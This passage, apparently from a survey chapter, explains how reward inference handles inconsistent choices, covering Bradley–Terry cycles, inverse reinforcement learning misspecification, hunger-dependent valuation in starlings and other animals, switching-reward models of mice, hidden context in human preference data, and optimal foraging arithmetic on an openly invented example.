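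Xing tests whether any single set of scores could fit the data by adding up log odds around loops. If every option has a score, the log odds for a pair are the difference between their scores. In a loop from X to Y to Z and back to X, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. Xing also proves that if every loop adds up to zero and the comparisons connect all the options, some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. For the animal with the cycle, the total is 1.386 + 1.386 + 0.405 = 3.18, so no set of scores can reproduce its choice probabilities exactly.

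Values of β that differ from pair to pair will usually fail this test, but some defaults pass it. If people favour short answers by a fixed amount, every loop still adds up to zero. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, and the fitted reward includes the preference for brevity. Likewise, if a bird is wary of red dishes and the peanuts always come in a red dish, peanuts will look less valuable in every comparison without producing any cycle.

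When the log odds around a loop do not add up to zero, the fit is a projection, which keeps the part of the log odds that scores can reproduce and discards the part that circulates around the loop. In the cycle example, the log odds add up to 3.18, so the circulating part is a third of that, or 1.06, for each of the three pairs. Subtracting it leaves 0.33 for X over Y and 0.33 for Y over Z, which gives X, Y and Z scores of 0.33, 0 and −0.33. The exact scores for X and Z are a little closer to zero, at 0.27 and −0.27, because the projection is accurate only for choices near 50:50.

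The projection can put a worse item first even if the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three items with true values of 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults. The second item's advantage over the worst is obvious, while the best item's advantages are subtle. At one strength of the effect, people choose the best item over the second 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60%, and the second over the worst 88%. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, the best item wins 120 times and the second wins 128 times, because it beats the worst so often. The Bradley–Terry scores put the items in the same order as these totals, at about 0.98 for the best item, 1.11 for the second and 0 for the worst. Collecting more comparisons would only make the wrong order more certain. Ranking the items by how many pairs each wins by majority would give the right order here.

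An even split can therefore mean that two options are close in value or that the chooser cannot easily see the difference. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as closeness in value. If β is unknown, repeating the comparison cannot distinguish the two cases, because the choices depend only on the product of β and Δ. Even when β is known, learning from a less attentive chooser takes many more comparisons. A learner needs at least 4 comparisons when β = 1, and at least 325 when β = 0.1, to tell whether one option is one unit better or one unit worse than another with at most a 5% chance of error.

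Response times can help show how much two options differ. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, and average times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Researchers who record an animal's choices can usually time them. However, a long delay may also mean that the animal was distracted, and this experiment tested perception rather than preference.

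Xing also looked for circulation in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Circulation made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes. Sampling error creates some circulation by itself, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and the probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.008, which is strong evidence that no single set of scores produced the votes.

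The misfit is small, however. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after roughly correcting for sampling error. The pooled fit to the invented animal loses about 0.13 bits per choice, nearly forty times the uncorrected figure. In the X, Y, Z example, circulation makes up 84% of the total.

The Arena result is also somewhat fragile, since the probability rose to 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Inattention is only one possible cause, because pooling votes from many people with different prompts and tastes could produce cycles too. A score per model is a good summary of which models tend to win in the Arena. It may not measure quality, though, because a shared preference for long or confident answers would leave no circulation to detect.

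### How wrong the behavioural model can be

No behavioural model is exactly right, so it is important to know which errors matter most. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for sequences of actions. In their setting, an agent with a true reward behaves according to one model, while a learner with unlimited data assumes another and infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. They then ask whether the same course of action is best under both the inferred and true rewards, and, more strictly, whether both rewards rank every possible course of action in the same order.

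Assuming Boltzmann choice works fairly well by the weaker standard. The inferred reward has the right best course of action whenever the agent, in every situation, takes the best available action most often and every other action at least occasionally, even if its errors do not follow the Boltzmann formula. A jay that takes the wrong dish on 20% of its visits, however much is at stake, would still reveal which dish is best. If the learner instead assumes that the agent never errs, any misspecification removes this guarantee.

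This is consistent with Xing's example, in which the majority was right every time and the ranking still came out wrong, because the two learners are constrained differently. Xing's learner must give each item the same value in every pair, and no such values fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate's learner can give the same action a different reward in every situation, so some reward always fits exactly, but it learns nothing about one situation from another. For the invented animal, it would infer that A is better after lean training and B after rich training, and could infer nothing about a third condition.

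By the stricter standard, the only acceptable error in a Boltzmann choice model is a wrong β (or temperature, which is 1/β). A wrong β multiplies all the inferred differences by the same factor, so the order of all options and plans stays the same. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

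Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that a wrong temperature only rescales the reward, and they calculate the resulting loss. If someone uses the rescaled reward to plan in a new environment and keeps the wrong β, the plan will be somewhat too careful or too careless. The loss grows at most with the square of the relative error in β, so its upper limit is 25 times higher when β is 50% off than when it is 10% off. More demonstrations do not remove this loss.

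This tolerance applies only when β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, not when it differs between situations, as in Xing's model, or between individuals. If one jay is twice as careful as another, a learner who assumes the same β for both will conclude that the more careful jay cares twice as much about peanuts. A wrong β also matters when comparing the inferred reward with something measured separately, such as the cost of the food.

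Errors about delay and about the effects of actions are more serious. Many models include a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate found that if the learner assumes the wrong discount rate, or is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to identify even the best course of action. Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that the inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one, however small the mistake.

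Two rewards that are impossible to tell apart at one discount rate can lead to very different behaviour at a slightly different rate. As a strange but possible example, suppose a bird counts each reward at 90% of the value it would have had one step earlier. It gains 900 seeds for landing on a certain perch and loses 1,000 when it leaves on the next step. At landing, the later loss counts as 900 seeds, so the two cancel and the bird ignores the perch, as it would if neither existed. At 91%, the loss counts as 910 seeds, so each visit leaves the bird 10 seeds worse off and it should avoid the perch. The gain and loss can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny difference in the rate can change behaviour this way. This is worrying because, as van der Laan and colleagues note, choices do not reveal the discount rate without further assumptions.

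In the same paper, Skalse and Abate prove that a small change in behaviour can also produce a large error, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward. One way this can happen is when preferences are weak. A jay that values peanuts 0.01 above raisins takes them 50.25% of the time, and a jay with the opposite preference takes them 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour is almost identical, but Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the strength of preferences and treats the two rewards as complete opposites. Confusing the two does little harm if both preferences are in fact weak, but it could do a lot if they only look weak because the chooser had trouble seeing the difference.

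Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also start with a worst case. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, they can construct, for any data set, a person who differs only slightly from the learner's model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They do this by giving the person a special liking for exactly the actions in the data set, but not for almost identical ones. They consider such people unlikely to exist.

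They then rule them out by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes them more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error of the behavioural model, so a better model gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which the assumption fails.

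Hong and colleagues' experiments were consistent with the hopeful result. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, they simulated people who misjudged the physics, undervalued the future or had not finished learning the task. They also trained a program to imitate ten real players, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed these players were near-perfect pilots could wrongly infer that they wanted to land where they came down. The researchers changed the learner's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards the real players. As they did so, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell, and a small error in the model never produced a large error in the inferred reward.

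Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the rewards' parameters, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still recommend opposite actions. Much of the disagreement is about which rewards the learner considers possible. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward, including absurd ones like the perch, but they agree that a narrower set might avoid some of their negative results if it contains the true reward.

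For animals, this is a reason to restrict the reward to a few things the species plausibly wants, such as food, safety and rest, and to measure delays and outcomes directly. It is also a reason to improve the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human biases led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

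### When noise is the right model

Noise is a good explanation when mistakes become rarer as more is at stake and when the context makes no difference. The first condition held for the people who judged the tilted bars. The curve Xing fitted to their choices implies error rates of about 24% when the bars differed by one step, 9% at two steps and 3% at three. An experimenter could test the jay the same way by offering it one peanut against two, then one against four, and so on. If the jay took the larger pile 80% of the time whatever its size, something else would be causing its errors, perhaps habit or a failure to look. A Boltzmann learner would then assign the same difference in value, 1.39, to one extra peanut as to twenty.

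Even where errors shrink as the noise model predicts, they may shrink at different rates for different individuals. The steepness of the curve, which plays the role of β, varied sixfold among the people judging the bars. β can also vary within one animal. In Xing's terms, Rivalan and colleagues' mice had a lower β for volume than for probability until they had practised. A learner can still use the noise model, but it should estimate β separately for each individual and each kind of difference, and it needs information besides the choices to separate β from value.

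For the second condition, *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Seshadri and colleagues' model, in which single options raise or lower each other's appeal. It adds terms for each pair of other options, each group of three, and so on. In a pure noise model all these context terms are zero, so a learner who has choices from several menus can test whether they differ from zero by more than chance.

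A good fit to Bradley–Terry does not prove that the scores measure preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that the model fits perfectly whenever the winners are drawn from one collection and the losers, independently, from another. A developer who pairs answers from a good chatbot with answers from a bad one, and labels the good chatbot's answers as winners, will get such data without asking anyone what they prefer. The scores then measure how much more common an answer is in the first collection than in the second.

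The amounts of food never varied in the invented record, so it cannot show whether the animal errs less often when the stakes are higher. Context did affect the animal's choices in some way, since the log odds of choosing B over A rose by 1.83 between the conditions. The totals are consistent with Boltzmann choice within each condition, but the noise model cannot explain why the two conditions differ.

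## Modelling inconsistency as a hidden internal state

Another possible explanation for the invented animal's switch from A to B is that its values change with its condition. The learner then writes the reward as $r(i, h)$, where $i$ is the option and $h$ is a hidden state such as hunger, thirst or a shortage of some nutrient. The animal may follow the Boltzmann formula exactly in each state, and its choices look inconsistent only because the record mixes several states.

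### Hunger and decoys in starlings

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this explanation on starlings that pecked coloured keys for food. After each peck the bird waited, received its food, and then waited another 60 seconds for the next trial. The two main options, here called large and small, had the same ratio of food to delay, which strongly predicts what starlings prefer. Two decoy options had a worse ratio.

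| Option | Food units | Delay | Food per minute, including the 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 4.3 |
| Small | 2 | 4 s | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 3.8 |
| Tiny decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.9 |

The two decoys have equally poor ratios, but a bird trained with the slow decoy eats more during a session than one trained with the tiny decoy. Any difference in preference might therefore come from the decoy itself or from how much the bird has eaten.

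The researchers separated these causes with three conditions, and each bird experienced both a high-intake and a low-intake treatment. The first condition had no decoys, but the birds received free food matching what the decoys would have supplied. The other two had decoys. In one of them intake could differ, and in the other extra food equalised it.

| Decoys | Intake | Birds | Preference for large over small |
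|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Differed | 10 | Stronger after low intake (p < 0.008) |
| Present | Free to differ | 6 | Stronger after low intake (p = 0.06) |
| Present | Equalised | 6 | No detectable difference (p = 0.68) |

The birds whose intake was free to differ also appeared to break the rules of rational choice, but only when the researchers compared trials from different treatments. When they compared two-option trials from the low-intake treatment with three-option trials from the high-intake treatment, the small option's share rose with the extra option present (p = 0.049), an apparent violation of regularity. The ratio between large and small also changed (p = 0.039), an apparent violation of the constant-ratio rule. In trials from the same sessions, when the birds were equally hungry, the researchers found no significant violation in either group. The invented data set allows only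 the first kind of comparison, in which a difference in hunger can look like irrational choice.

The direction of the effect is also evidence against the decoys as its cause. Birds trained with the slow decoy had a weaker preference for the large option, as expected from their higher intake. Some psychological theories predict the opposite, because they hold that an option becomes more appealing when it is clearly better than another, and the large option offers the same food as the slow decoy after half the delay.

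The groups were small, and a test with six birds could easily miss a moderate effect of the decoys. The researchers also did not test the two groups against each other, because individual starlings differ too much in how much food they need. The result without decoys is stronger evidence, since food alone shifted the preference. In a later thesis on hunger and rationality in starlings, Barnett (2007) found no breaches of rationality.

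Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain why hunger matters with a curve that relates a bird's reserves to its fitness, meaning its prospects of survival and reproduction. The curve is concave (it keeps rising but gets flatter) because a meal adds more to a hungry bird's fitness than to a full one's. Choosing the small option is always a mistake in this model, but a well-fed bird loses less fitness by it. If birds make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, well-fed birds will choose the small option more often than hungry birds.

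For example, suppose fitness is the square root of reserves. A bird with 4 units reaches 9 with the large option and 6 with the small one, a fitness difference of 3 − 2.45 = 0.55. A bird with 20 units reaches 25 or 22, a fitness difference of only 0.31. With β = 2, the hungrier bird takes the large option 75% of the time and the better-fed bird 65%. In this model, being well fed can weaken the preference for the large option but cannot reverse it.

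Hunger may also affect how carefully a bird chooses. The starlings took longer to start pecking after high intake, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that the birds may have paid less attention to the options. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that hunger made monkeys' choices more consistent while their preference scores stayed about the same. A learner would model that as a change in β with the values unchanged, but choices between two foods cannot distinguish this from a change in values.

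### Jays, hummingbirds and the limits of hunger

Schuck-Paim and colleagues also asked whether hunger could explain two published cases of apparently irrational choice. In one, Waite gave grey jays, which store food, 25 choices between tubes. Some jays chose between one raisin and three, while others chose between two tubes with one raisin each. All the jays then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside another. The three raisins probably seemed more dangerous to reach.

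The jays that had seen only single raisins were more willing to go deep for three. This looked like a violation of IIA, because options no longer available had affected the choice. But these jays had collected about 25 raisins by then, while the others had collected about 62. A jay with a small store has more to gain from extra raisins, so it can reasonably take a greater risk.

In the other case, Bateson, Healy and Hurly offered hummingbirds two types of flower, one with 15 microlitres of a 40% sugar solution and the other with 45 microlitres of a 30% solution. The birds' preference for the larger volume grew when a third type, with 10 microlitres at 35%, was present. Schuck-Paim and colleagues put the energy gain at 81.9 joules per second for the small-volume flower, 92.0 for the large-volume one and 59.5 for the decoy. The birds visited the decoy about 20% of the time, so they probably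 took in less energy when it was there. Hunger would then have increased their preference for the large-volume flower, which had the highest rate of gain.

Nobody measured these birds' reserves, so both explanations remain conjectures. The jay case is more convincing because one group had collected more than twice as much food as the other. If the hummingbirds split their remaining visits evenly between the two original flowers, the decoy would have cut their average gain by only about 6%. They could have made up the loss by feeding more often.

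Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animal choice, and they warn that the direction of its effect is hard to predict. Their hungrier starlings were more willing to wait for a large meal, but other experimenters have found that hunger makes animals more impulsive. Anyone who invokes hunger after seeing the data can therefore explain a shift in either direction.

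Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, report that cuttlefish normally chose two shrimps over one, but chose one over two significantly more often after six trials in which they earned a small reward for choosing one shrimp over none. Fullness did not cause this reversal, because cuttlefish that simply ate six small shrimps beforehand still preferred two.

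### Hunger at the time of learning

So far, $h$ has meant the animal's state when it chooses, but its state when it first learned about a food can also matter. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, twelve starlings learned about two coloured keys in separate sessions, one while hungry and the other after a meal. The keys always gave identical food. When the birds later chose between the keys, they preferred the one they had learned about while hungry.

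In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005) measured how much extra delay offset this preference. The key that starlings had encountered after a meal always gave food after 10 seconds. The key they had encountered while hungry took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. At equal delays the birds strongly preferred the key from the hungry sessions, and they became indifferent only when it took 17.5 seconds. Pompilio and Kacelnik found no sign that the birds had misremembered the delays.

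The effect also occurs in distantly related animals. According to *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), Behmer, Pompilio and Kacelnik gave locusts peppermint-flavoured grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when they were less hungry. The locusts later preferred peppermint, and the preference reversed when the researchers swapped the flavours. Kacelnik calls this mechanism state-dependent valuation. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* reports consistent results in pigeons and fish. Effort can have the same effect as hunger. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes starlings that preferred a signal they had earned with 16 short flights to one they had earned with four, although the reward was the same.

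A learner who records an animal's hunger only at the time of choice can infer the wrong rewards. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes an experiment by Aw and colleagues in which animals preferred the option they had learned about while deprived of food, whether or not they were deprived during the test. A learner with only the test data would find that current hunger made little difference, and would conclude that one of two identical rewards was better. To avoid this mistake, the learner needs the animal's feeding history during training.

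### Whether valuing food by past hunger is adaptive

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2012), in *The ecological rationality of state-dependent valuation*, propose a model in which natural selection could produce a seemingly wasteful preference for the slower of two equal rewards. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, restate the model and dispute the conclusion.

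The model simulates an animal over a winter of 500 steps. Conditions are either good or sparse, and have a 2% chance of changing at each step. The animal cannot observe which conditions it is in. It uses one unit of reserves per step, can store up to 10 units, and dies if its reserves reach zero. A risky food source yields 1.8 units on average in good conditions and 0.8 in sparse ones, while a safe source yields 1.4 and 1.2. Both sources are available on half the steps, and only one on the rest.

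The animal keeps a value $V$ for each source and picks the source with the higher value. After gaining $u$ units of food from a source at reserve level $R$, it updates that source's value to

$$V_{\text{new}} = 0.98\,V_{\text{old}} + 0.02\,u\,e^{k(R-5)}.$$

If $k$ is zero, hunger has no effect on what the animal learns. McNamara and colleagues found that $k = -0.2$ gave the best survival. A unit of food then counts as 1.82 when reserves are at 2, but only 0.55 when they are at 8. Reserves tend to run low in sparse conditions, so the animal gives extra weight to what it learned there. This makes it favour the safe source, which is better when starvation is likely.

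Halpern and Seeman simulated 100,000 winters and compared this rule with simpler ones. One was to choose the safe source whenever possible. Another used only a single piece of memory: choose the risky source if it last gave 2 units, the safe source if it last gave none, and otherwise carry on as before. They also calculated how well an animal would do if it always knew the conditions. The harsher settings in the table lower the payoffs and let the animal choose on 90% of steps.

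| Rule | Survival, original settings | Survival, harsher settings |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the conditions | 91% | 86% |
| Always safe | 91% | 70% |
| One piece of memory | 85% | 74% |
| Values weighted by hunger | 80% | 5% |

The hunger-weighted rule did badly because its values change slowly. When conditions became sparse after a long good spell, the animal kept choosing the risky source for some time.

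This is a strong objection to the model as an explanation of how the behaviour evolved, since selection in that environment should favour the simpler rules. It does not count against the experiments showing that animals behave this way. Halpern and Seeman also acknowledge that the hunger-weighted rule has the advantage of not requiring the animal to know in advance which source is safe, and they suggest that animals might combine it with a rule that tracks current conditions. Kacelnik told them that the preference is short-lived, and that animals start to favour the better source once they have experienced both in the same state. A learner should therefore not assume that the extra value is a lasting part of what the animal wants.

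### Fitting rewards that switch

When nobody has recorded the hidden state, a program can try to infer it from behaviour. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, called SWIRL, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. In their model, an animal is always in one of a few hidden modes, each with its own map of how rewarding different places are. The animal chooses its moves by a version of the Boltzmann formula that accounts for future rewards. At each step it may switch modes, with a probability that depends on its current mode and location. The reward for being in a place can also depend on where the animal has just been.

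The method works as follows:

1. The researcher picks the number of modes, and the program starts from a guess at the reward maps and the switching probabilities.
2. For each step in the recording, the program calculates how likely the animal was to be in each mode. Suppose a mouse at a junction seems equally likely to be seeking water or heading home, and would turn left 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. If it turns left, the probability that it was seeking water rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. The full calculation also uses the moves before and after.
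3. The program re-estimates each reward map from all the moves, so that this left turn counts 82% towards the water map and 18% towards the home map. It updates the switching probabilities in a similar way.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the fit stops improving. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation.

Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to recordings of ten water-deprived mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations. One location had a port that supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers divided the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, fitted the model to 80% of them and tested its predictions on the rest. The model fitted best with three modes, which the researchers named water, home and explore. In the water mode, the highest inferred reward was at the water port, although the model had no information about where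 the water was. Visits to the port usually came near the end of a period in the water mode.

That is encouraging, but nobody measured the mice's thirst, and there may also be another explanation for the inferred rewards. In the explore mode, a mouse already at the port had an inferred reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. But a mouse that wanted only water would also leave if it had learned that the port would stay dry for a while. The higher reward inferred for leaving may therefore come from the mouse's belief that the port would stay dry.

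Thirst and hunger also build up over time, which a model cannot easily capture if its next mode depends only on the current mode and location. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaced the switching probabilities with a small neural network that has a memory of earlier steps. The new model found the same three goals in the same maze and predicted the mice's moves better, typically assigning a probability of about 52% to each actual move in the test data, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

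The hidden states may blend into one another rather than being distinct modes. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* describes a method that blends several reward maps in proportions that change over time. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, also object to sharp boundaries, because an animal can do two things at once, such as sniffing while it walks. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward for each action as random, noting that signals from dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards, vary a lot from trial to trial. A gradual model seems more natural for hunger, while distinct modes may suit a mouse that has just finished drinking and sets off for home.

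### Hidden context in human comparisons

Human choices in preference data can also depend on hidden states. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data used to fit the reward. It could be the day of the week, the instructions people were following, or who was choosing. In their model, each option $a$ has utility $u(a, z)$ in context $z$, and the person picks the option with the higher utility.

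Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. With unlimited data and every pair equally common, the Borda count of an option is its average probability of beating the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b P(a \text{ over } b),$$

where $n$ is the number of options. This is why the scores for X, Y and Z followed their total numbers of wins.

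A Borda count reflects how often people prefer an option but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grant is worth 10 units to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 unit to each of the other 80%. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, and a Bradley–Terry fit scores mentioning it 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

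More comparisons would not help, because users would make the same choices if the information were worth only 2 units to low-income students. The average benefit would then be −0.4, and the chatbot should leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of average utilities from such comparisons alone. The same problem arises with an animal that badly needs salt one day in five and slightly prefers grain on the other days.

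The standard fit gives the right order in some cases, such as when hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every option, as when a judge's impression of each answer fluctuates a little. The grant example does not meet this condition because income affects the value of one option much more than the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of values for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and

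$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then calculate how much of the total variation in value comes from differences between the options. A low share suggests that hidden context matters.

They tried this on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without saying which was which. The method therefore detected that something was missing, but it could not identify the cause, because random errors in judgement also widen the range of values.

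The ranges can still be used to score answers more cautiously. A standard fit to the combined data gave the harmful answer a higher reward for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Another version of the new method, which scored each answer near the bottom of its range, reduced this to 13%. This version was 66% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the standard fit.

### How a free state can explain anything

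For the invented animal, the hidden-state model gives A an advantage of 1.39 when the animal is hungrier and B an advantage of 0.45 when it is better fed. This fits the totals perfectly, but only because the learner has used two numbers to describe two proportions. The model makes no prediction for a third condition. Nor does the fit show that the animal had a single state in each condition. The animal could have taken A whenever it was hungry and B whenever it was full, and been hungry on 80% of visits after lean training and 39% after rich training.

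A model with unrestricted hidden states can fit any set of choices. For the animal that chose X over Y 80% of the time, Y over Z 80% and Z over X 60%, a learner could infer one state whenever X and Y were on offer, another for Y and Z, and a third for Z and X. Setting the difference in value between the two options to 1.39, 1.39 and 0.41 in these states reproduces the cycle exactly. Two states are enough to reproduce a decoy effect, one for when the decoy is present and one for when it is absent.

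Testing the model on new data does not fully solve this problem. In Sheng and colleagues' maze results, the typical probability that the model assigned to the mouse's actual move in the test data rose from 42% with one goal to 52% with three and 59% with six. They chose three partly because the gains were shrinking and partly because they could name all three. In recordings of a robot arm, they found that extra goals split the behaviour into fragments too short to interpret.

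A better safeguard is to mix the menus at random within a session, so that an animal's hunger at the start of a trial cannot depend on the menu it is about to see. An animal whose state varies independently of the menu is a random-utility chooser, so its choices must satisfy regularity and the triangle inequality. The X, Y, Z cycle violates the triangle inequality, so hunger that varied independently of the menu could not have produced it.

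A theory of what the state does also helps. In the invented data set, A always provides more food than B, so the concave fitness curve could make a well-fed animal nearly indifferent but not make it prefer B. Some other effect of hunger would have to explain the reversal; for example, a well-fed animal might care more about the eight extra seconds it takes to handle A.

Measuring hunger would make the model easier to test. Suppose the experimenter had weighed the animal and set hunger, $h$, at 1 for its weight after lean training and 0 for its weight after rich training. If A's advantage changes linearly with hunger, it equals −0.45 + 1.83$h$. At a weight halfway between the two, the animal should choose A about 62% of the time. If it chose A 85% of the time at that weight, or if its preference reversed while its weight stayed the same, this version of the hunger model would be wrong.

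## Modelling inconsistency as inference about the environment

The invented animal may have wanted the same thing throughout and changed only its beliefs about which environment it was in. On this reading, the reward stays fixed and the learner models the animal's expectations about how soon it will find the next item, what that item will be, and how long present conditions will last. A large nut is as good a food in a rich wood as in a poor one, but the animal gives up more by spending ten seconds opening it in the rich wood, where another meal is a second away.

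### The price of a second

Behavioural ecologists put a number on that cost with a model from the 1960s. As *Optimal Foraging* describes it, a forager tries to gain as much energy per unit of time as it can over the long run. It can eat only what it meets, and it has to stop searching while it handles an item. Each second of handling is therefore a second of lost searching. If a well-run search of the habitat brings in γ units of food per second, an item with energy $e$ and handling time $h$ is worth

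$$v = e - \gamma h.$$

The learner takes γ to be the intake rate from the best way of foraging. For the invented animal, this is 0.5 units per second after lean training (eating only A) and 1 unit per second after rich training (eating only B).

| | Lean, 10 s of search | Rich, 1 s of search |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate γ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worth of A (10 units, 10 s) | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
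| Worth of B (3 units, 2 s) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| A minus B | 3 | −1 |

Such a table is easy to check, because the value of the better item should equal the reward forgone during the search before it, which is γ times the search time. This gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 for A in the lean condition and 1 × 1 = 1 for B in the rich one, which match the table.

With these values and β = 0.46, Boltzmann choice gives A 80% of the time after lean training and 39% after rich training, the same as the recorded shares. The learner has fitted only one number, β, to two proportions, whereas the hidden-state model needed two. The animal's reward is one unit of value per unit of food in both conditions. (The data are invented, so the close fit says nothing about real animals.)

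The model also makes predictions for untested conditions. The difference between A and B is 7 − 8γ, so preference flips when γ reaches 0.875, which happens when search takes about 1.4 seconds. The animal should take A about 60% of the time when search takes 3 seconds, and about 23% of the time when it takes half a second.

A can be appetising and still be worth zero. An animal that met A alone in the rich condition would do equally well by eating it or walking on. If search takes half a second, γ is 1.2 and A is worth −2, so the animal should leave it even though it is good food. An observer who took this as dislike would infer the wrong reward. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty says that foragers mostly decide whether to spend time on the item in front of them or keep looking, and that some apparent irrationality may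 come from offering them two items at once.

The learner still has to decide what the animal believes γ to be. The table assumes that the animal knows the rate a perfect forager would get. But an animal that takes B a fifth of the time in the lean condition gets 0.47 units per second, and by the same calculation it gets 0.94 in the rich condition. If it judges the habitat by its own intake, the best-fitting β is 0.44 and the predicted shares of A are 81% in the lean condition and 45% in the rich one. A true share of 45% would quite often produce 39 choices of A in 100, so the learner can't tell from the record which rate the animal uses.

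Real animals also have to learn γ, which can make their choices inconsistent even within one condition. Fawcett and colleagues describe the simplest model of a changing world, which has two states and a fixed chance of leaving each one at every step. If the chance of leaving a state is 5%, it lasts 20 steps on average. When the two chances add up to less than 1, conditions tend to persist, so recent luck is evidence about the near future.

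Suppose the invented animal lives in such a world and thinks there is a probability $p$ that conditions are rich. Its expected γ is then 0.5 + 0.5$p$ and A's advantage is 3 − 4$p$, so it should prefer B only if it is more than 75% sure that conditions are rich. Suppose also that it finds the next tray quickly 80% of the time in rich conditions and 20% of the time in lean ones. If $p$ starts at 50%, a quick find raises it to 80% and a slow one lowers it to 20%. With β = 0.46, the animal takes A from the next tray 48% of the time after a quick find and 73% after a slow one. Someone who recorded only the trays and the choices would attribute the difference to noise.

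Past conditions can influence real animals in this way. Fawcett and colleagues note that honeybees trained on a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a feeder that drops to 20% than bees that have only ever had 20%. Such contrast effects also occur in bumblebees, starlings and several mammals, but researchers have looked for them without success in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens and pigeons. The formula explains the bees' behaviour, since a bee that expects better flowers nearby has a higher γ and more to lose by staying, but it doesn't explain why pigeons should be different.

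### When the menu is a forecast

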